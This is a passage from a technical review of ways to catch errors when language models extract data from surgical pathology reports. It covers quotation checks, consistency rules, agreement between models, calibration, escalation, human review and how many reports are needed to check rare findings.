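In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, Lee, Vaid and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter model FastChat-T5 on 84 thyroid cancer reports from one American hospital. It agreed with each of two human reviewers on 89% of answers, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 99%. The model could not process a long report at once, so the researchers gave it the three passages that seemed most relevant to each question. Current models can read the whole report, so the 89% is a poor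 guide to their performance.

The best models of late 2026 would probably improve on most of the scores in the review, especially for clearly stated facts.

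## Checks that catch wrong values

A hospital that extracts facts from thousands of reports into a new database, with no reference standard for them, needs a way to find the wrong values, because a published accuracy figure cannot identify them. Software can check every value for a supporting quotation, a contradiction, a second model's disagreement or a low probability, and people can check some values by hand. Even together, these checks miss some errors.

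### Supporting quotations

The simplest check is to have the model quote the passage that supports each value. A program then searches the report for that quote and rejects the value if it can't find it.

Ge and Qiu (2026) used this check in *One state, many questions* to prepare labels for Opsis, a system that answers questions about microscope slides. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna extracted fields such as grade, necrosis and lymphovascular invasion from 8,138 TCGA reports, with a quotation for every value. In each batch, 1% to 2% of the records had a quotation that did not match the report, and the researchers repaired or dropped those records.

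A match proves only that the words are in the report. "HER2 negative" appears in the example breast biopsy report in the first section, but it describes the patient's 2014 cancer. The check also can't find omissions, because a model that wrongly answers "not stated" provides no quotation to check.

Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, therefore added a check of meaning. Their system searches clinical notes from Dallas for six possible symptoms of bowel cancer and for a family history of the disease. A program first compares each quotation with the note. A language model then checks whether the passage describes this patient, is still current and directly supports the finding. If "denies rectal bleeding" is quoted as evidence of bleeding, it should pass the first check but fail the second. When the answer is "no", the system searches the note for evidence it missed. It tries to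 correct doubtful answers up to five times before referring them to a person.

On 4,033 clinician-labelled answers, precision rose from 76.4% with a single model to 84.9% with the full system. The system referred only 1.5% of the answers, about 60, to a human reviewer. But the published scores imply that it still produced about 90 false positives and missed about 210 of the 702 true findings. Even if every referred answer was wrong, about four fifths of the errors never reached a reviewer.

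### Rules that link fields

Some fields depend on each other. The code pN0 means that the lymph nodes contain no cancer, so a record with pN0 and two positive nodes must contain an error. A program can check every record for such contradictions with very little computation.

These are some errors that a model could make on the example breast biopsy report:

| Wrong value | Quotation check | Consistency rule |
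|---|---|---|
| Margin "clear", although the report does not mention it | Caught if the model invents a quotation | Caught: a core biopsy has no surgical margin |
| Grade 3, from the DCIS | Missed: "nuclear grade 3" is in the report | Caught: 3 + 2 + 1 is 6, which is grade 2 |
| HER2 negative, from the 2014 cancer | Missed: the words are in the report | Caught: a score of 2+ needs a gene test result |
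| PR "not stated" | Missed: the model has nothing to quote | Missed: no other field contradicts it |
| Right side, if the doctor dictated the wrong one | Missed | Missed |

The rules need extra fields. For example, a program can detect the wrong grade only if the model also extracts the three Nottingham component scores.

Mallick and Roy applied nine rules to their 1,113 mouth cancer reports. In October 2026, they compared two generative models (GLM-5.3-flash and Qwen3.5 9B) and two decision models (Tev1 4B and Nimble 9B). Decision models, which appeared in September 2026, pick one option from a list for each question and return a probability for every option.

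| Model | Mean accuracy over 25 fields | Reports with all fields right | Involved margins found, out of 33 | Reports that broke a rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 98.6% | 73.3% | 31 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.8% | 5.7% | 23 | 66 |
| Tev1 4B | 91.7% | 10.0% | 16 | 91 |
| Nimble 9B | 86.2% | 1.8% | 25 | 112 |

Less accurate models broke more rules, but most of their errors broke none. Nimble made at least one error in about 1,093 reports, but only 112 of its records contained a contradiction. GLM-5.3-flash made an error in about 297 reports, and at most 22 of those broke a rule. Nimble often recorded small tumours as T0, which means no tumour, and the rules did not test that code. Tev1 often recorded bone as "not involved" when the surgeon had removed no bone, an error that contradicts no other field.

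Even the reference standard broke a rule in 23 reports. Someone may have entered a value wrongly, or the pathologist's report may contradict itself. An alert is therefore a reason to reread the report. A program that changed one field to match another could replace a correct value with a wrong one.

### Agreement between two models

If two models give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Ge and Qiu therefore audited their labels by having a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, extract the same fields from 320 reports across 32 TCGA cancer projects. Where both models gave a value, they agreed in 97% to 100% of reports, depending on the field, and contradicted each other in only 8 of 1,100 pairs of values. Kappa ranged from 0.78 for immune cells in the tumour to 0.98 for invasion around nerves.

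In most of the disagreements, one model gave a value and the other gave none. This makes the audit a useful addition to the quotation check, which can't detect omissions. But the audit compared the two models with each other, not with a pathologist, so it doesn't measure how accurate either one is.

Two models can make the same mistake because they are trained on similar public text, may misread the same confusing sentence, and usually get the same prompt. If the prompt defines a HER2 score of 2+ as equivocal in all cases, both models may record the result as equivocal even when a gene test was negative.

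*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake on multiple-choice exam questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

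For a yes-or-no field, the probability that two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on ρ, the correlation between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of reports and the other in 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of reports. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%. If the first model makes every mistake the second makes, both are wrong in 5% of reports, and comparing their outputs reveals none of the second model's errors.

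Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to explain why pairing models from different families helps so little. They tested 15 open-weight models on general factual claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, the share was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a hospital should probably choose the most accurate second model it can run, whichever company made it.

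A version of the consistency rule that needs no correct answers was also tested. Each model received a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, but a model that accepts only the false claim looks as consistent as one that accepts only the true claim. A model that wrongly records ER as negative would probably also deny that it is positive, so this check would miss the error.

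Comparing models can also create a lot of work for reviewers. In Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' study of children's kidney biopsy reports, disagreements between Gemma and Llama put 21.4% of all values in a high-priority queue for clinicians and another 10.9% in a medium-priority queue. Reviewers would have to check about a third of the values, many of them false alarms, and would still miss errors that both models made.

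### Consensus among several models

Some teams build their systems around agreement between models. *Using Consensus-Based Reasoning and Large Language Models to Extract Structured Data* (2026), from a team that includes Marilyn Bui and Ghulam Rasool, covers more than 6,100 TCGA reports from ten organ systems and 510 reports from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Several models running on local computers extract each value and explain their choice. Three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) then check the answers against the report. Interviewed in *AI Tackles Pathology Report Complexity* (Allerton, 2026), Rasool says that in the last stage a consensus model chooses the final value and records its reasons.

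The automatic evaluation put mean accuracy at 84.9% on the TCGA reports and 88.2% on those from Moffitt. Pathologists also reviewed 138 randomly selected TCGA reports and found higher accuracy for several fields:

| Field | Accuracy in pathologists' review |
|---|---:|
| Behaviour (such as benign or malignant) | 100% |
| Tumour type | 99% |
| Grade | 96% |
| Site | 95% |
| Stage | 89% |
| Side | 88% |

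The automatic evaluation had given 88% for tumour type and 84% for stage, averaged over all the models. The evaluators may have been too strict, or the consensus may have been better than the individual models. These figures don't distinguish between the two explanations or show how much the consensus improved on the best single model. The evaluators' scores correlated at 0.93 or higher, but that doesn't prove they were right, especially as two of the three evaluators came from Alibaba's Qwen team.

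Biomarkers, which are test results such as receptor status that guide treatment, were much harder to extract, with an average accuracy of 70.6% in the Moffitt reports. Among breast cancer markers, Ki-67 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. In Allerton's interview, Bui explains that biomarker results may be in comments, tables, addenda or separate molecular reports, and may cover several samples or dates. If the result is in a document that the models never received, adding more models won't help. In *Employing Consensus-Based Reasoning with Locally Deployed LLMs for Enabling Structured Data Extraction*, an earlier version of the study, Bui, Chen and colleagues also describe trouble with ambiguous biopsy sites and with sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that a cancer is likely to reach.

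Comparing models takes less work if they recheck only the values on which they differ. *Whole body CT attenuation and volume charts from routine clinical scans* uses this method to exclude abnormal organs from a set of normal scans. An abnormality that every model misses would stay in the set.

Running one model several times is a weaker check. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) used repeated runs of Llama 3 8B to extract three heart measures from 500 reports on surgical patients. Voting across the runs raised accuracy from 85% to 89% for narrowing of the mitral valve and from 70% to 74% for leakage through it, but accuracy for the heart's pumping capacity stayed at 94%. When Mallick and Roy repeated all 25 questions on 100 reports, Nimble changed 3 of its 2,500 answers and Tev1 changed 6. Nimble's answers on tumour category were wrong about half the time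 in both runs, so checking for changed answers would have missed nearly all of these errors.

### Calibration

Many models can give a probability with each answer, which lets a hospital check the least certain answers first. This works best if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the answers with a probability near 0.85 are right.

To test this, researchers sort the answers into bins by probability, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean probability, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

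ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean probability_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Over all 25 fields, Nimble's ECE was 0.022 and Tev1's was 0.026, so their probabilities differed from their accuracy by two to three percentage points on average.

Tev1 failed seriously on bone invasion despite these low averages. Its mean probability was 0.845, but its accuracy was only 0.503. The specimen contained no bone in 532 of the reports, and Tev1 never chose the correct option, "bone not resected".

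The ECE for bone invasion was 0.370. As one of 25 fields, it could add at most 0.370 / 25, or about 0.015, to the pooled figure. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose that 25 fields have 100 answers each, and the model gives every answer a probability of 0.85. If 50 answers are right in one field and 87 in each of the other 24, the overall accuracy is 85.5%. The pooled ECE is only 0.005, while the ECE of the bad field is 0.35. Evaluations therefore have to measure calibration separately for each field.

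A reviewer who checked every answer with a probability below 0.95 would have seen roughly two thirds or more of Tev1's errors on bone invasion. Answers at or above 0.95 made up 60.0% of the total and were 98.9% accurate, which leaves about 184 errors across all fields, and Tev1 made about 553 errors on bone invasion alone. Mallick and Roy's conclusion that a probability threshold can't catch this kind of error is therefore stronger than their figures support. The risk of missing such errors is greater with a lower threshold, or if someone takes 0.845 to mean that only 15 answers in 100 are wrong.

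A well-calibrated model also can't correct a doctor's errors in the report. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, extracted the degree of narrowing in heart arteries from CT reports. For 110 of 1,077 arteries, the model disagreed with radiologists who had annotated the reports. A small gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers was a useful warning of these errors, but little help in predicting whether a later catheter examination would contradict the CT report. In a smaller group with both annotations and catheter results, the examination contradicted the extracted value for 42 arteries, and the model had read the report correctly for 38 of them.

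### Passing doubtful answers to a stronger model

Probabilities also make escalation possible. A small model answers everything, and a stronger model or a person replaces the answers whose probability is below a threshold. Mallick and Roy simulated several versions of this with Tev1:

| Method | Threshold | Answers replaced | Mean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tev1 alone | – | 0% | 91.7% |
| Escalate to Qwen3.5 9B | 0.66 | 8.3% | 92.7% |
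| Escalate to GLM-5.3-flash | 0.94 | 37.7% | 98.2% |
| GLM-5.3-flash for everything | – | – | 98.6% |
| Escalate to a person who is always right | 0.95 | 40.0% | 99.3% |

The Qwen row is the best result at any threshold, so escalation achieves little unless the second model is much better than the first.

Escalating only the doubtful answers to GLM-5.3-flash was nearly as accurate as using it for all of them, but left about 110 more errors among the 27,825 answers. The real difference could be larger, because the researchers tried the thresholds on the same reports they used to measure accuracy. The method also saves less than the 37.7% suggests. At any threshold of 0.8 or higher, GLM-5.3-flash would still have to read at least 89% of the reports, because each of those had one or more doubtful answers.

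GLM-5.3-flash ran on an outside company's computers, so any reports sent to it would leave the hospital. If privacy rules allow that, using the stronger model for every answer is simpler and more accurate. If they don't, the hospital needs a strong local model for the doubtful answers. Escalating only those answers makes sense when the strong model is too slow to answer every question.

### Human review

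The last row of the table assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. The lowest error rate that Shankar and colleagues cite for experienced staff is 5%. If the reviewer got that share of the escalated answers wrong, accuracy would be about 97.3%, lower than GLM-5.3-flash achieved alone. Accuracy could be lower still, since the escalated answers are probably harder than average.

Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer because the software suggested it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

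Comparing a value with a sentence is easier than interpreting a mammogram, so the effect may be smaller for extraction. Still, a highlighted quotation can draw the reviewer's attention away from a contradictory sentence elsewhere in the report. To measure accuracy, reviewers should read the whole report and record their own answers before they see the model's. This is slower than approving suggestions, so it suits a sample better than the daily list of alerts.

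Human reviewers can also focus on cases where an error would do the most harm. Mallick and Roy suggest human review of important findings, such as margins, when models disagree or the probability is low, and of records that break a rule. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of the remaining answers, because only that part of the plan can reveal errors where the models agree and the probability is high.

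### What to test locally

*Digital Registrar* was less accurate on TCGA reports, which is a reason for each hospital to test a system on its own reports. The test should use the same settings as routine work.

Those settings can matter a lot. On a sample of 200 reports, Nimble got the tumour category right in 49.0% when the researchers asked all 25 questions in one request, but in 85.0% when they asked only two. Among the 170 reports that stated a category, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 99.4%. This is probably because the software included all 25 questions in the prompt for each answer, so their options competed with each other. Tev1's answers on tumour category did not change.

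The figures also imply that, even with two questions, Nimble was right in only one of the 30 reports that stated no category and gave a category for the other 29. A hospital that tested only reports with a stated category would measure 99.4% accuracy and miss this problem.

Fields that affect treatment need the closest checking, particularly their rare values. In breast cancer, these fields include margins, lymph node status, ER, PR and HER2. Fields that reports often omit also need close checking, because models tend to fill them in. So do measurements that a model has to sort into ranges. Tev1 found only about half of the tumours that had invaded more than 10 mm, and usually placed the others in the 5 to 10 mm range. Extracting the number with the model and assigning the range with ordinary code is safer.

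For common values, a random sample of about 300 reports is a reasonable start. If the model gets a field right in 95% of them, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. The number of reports matters more than the number of answers, because answers about the same case tend to be right or wrong together. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* collected 460 answers about 23 cases and estimated that they carried as much information as 81 independent answers.

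### How many reports a rare finding requires

A sample of 300 reports is too small to check how reliably a model finds involved margins. Only 33 of the 1,113 mouth cancer reports (3.0%) had one, so 300 reports would contain about nine. A model could find all nine and still miss a quarter of the involved margins in the full archive.

Suppose that a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a model finds at least 90% of involved margins. If the true figure were exactly 90%, the model would find all n margins in a sample with probability 0.9ⁿ. This first drops below 5% when n is 29:

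0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The hospital therefore needs 29 involved margins with no misses. At a frequency of 3.0%, it would have to read about 980 reports to find that many. If the model misses some, the hospital needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Margins missed | Involved margins needed | Reports to read |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 29 | About 980 |
| 1 | 46 | About 1,550 |
| 2 | 61 | About 2,060 |

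The hospital has to choose the number of reports in advance. If it keeps adding reports until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer applies.

GLM-5.3-flash found 31 of 33 involved margins, or 94%. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be from about 80% to 99%. Even the full set of 1,113 reports is too small to show that it finds at least 90% of involved margins.

Checking only the reports that the model flags would not reveal any involved margins it missed, and checking a small sample of the others may not either. Tev1 missed 17 involved margins among the 1,094 reports it did not flag. A random sample of 100 of those reports would have about a one in five chance of containing none of the 17.

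Finding likely cases without using the model is more efficient. Staff could search the archive for phrases such as "margin involved" or "tumour at ink", or list patients who had a second operation soon after the first. They would then read those reports until they had enough involved margins for the test. Each method favours certain cases. A phrase search, for example, finds the plainest wording, which is also the easiest for a model to extract. The hospital should therefore combine several searches and still read a random sample, which can contain wording that nobody thought to search for.
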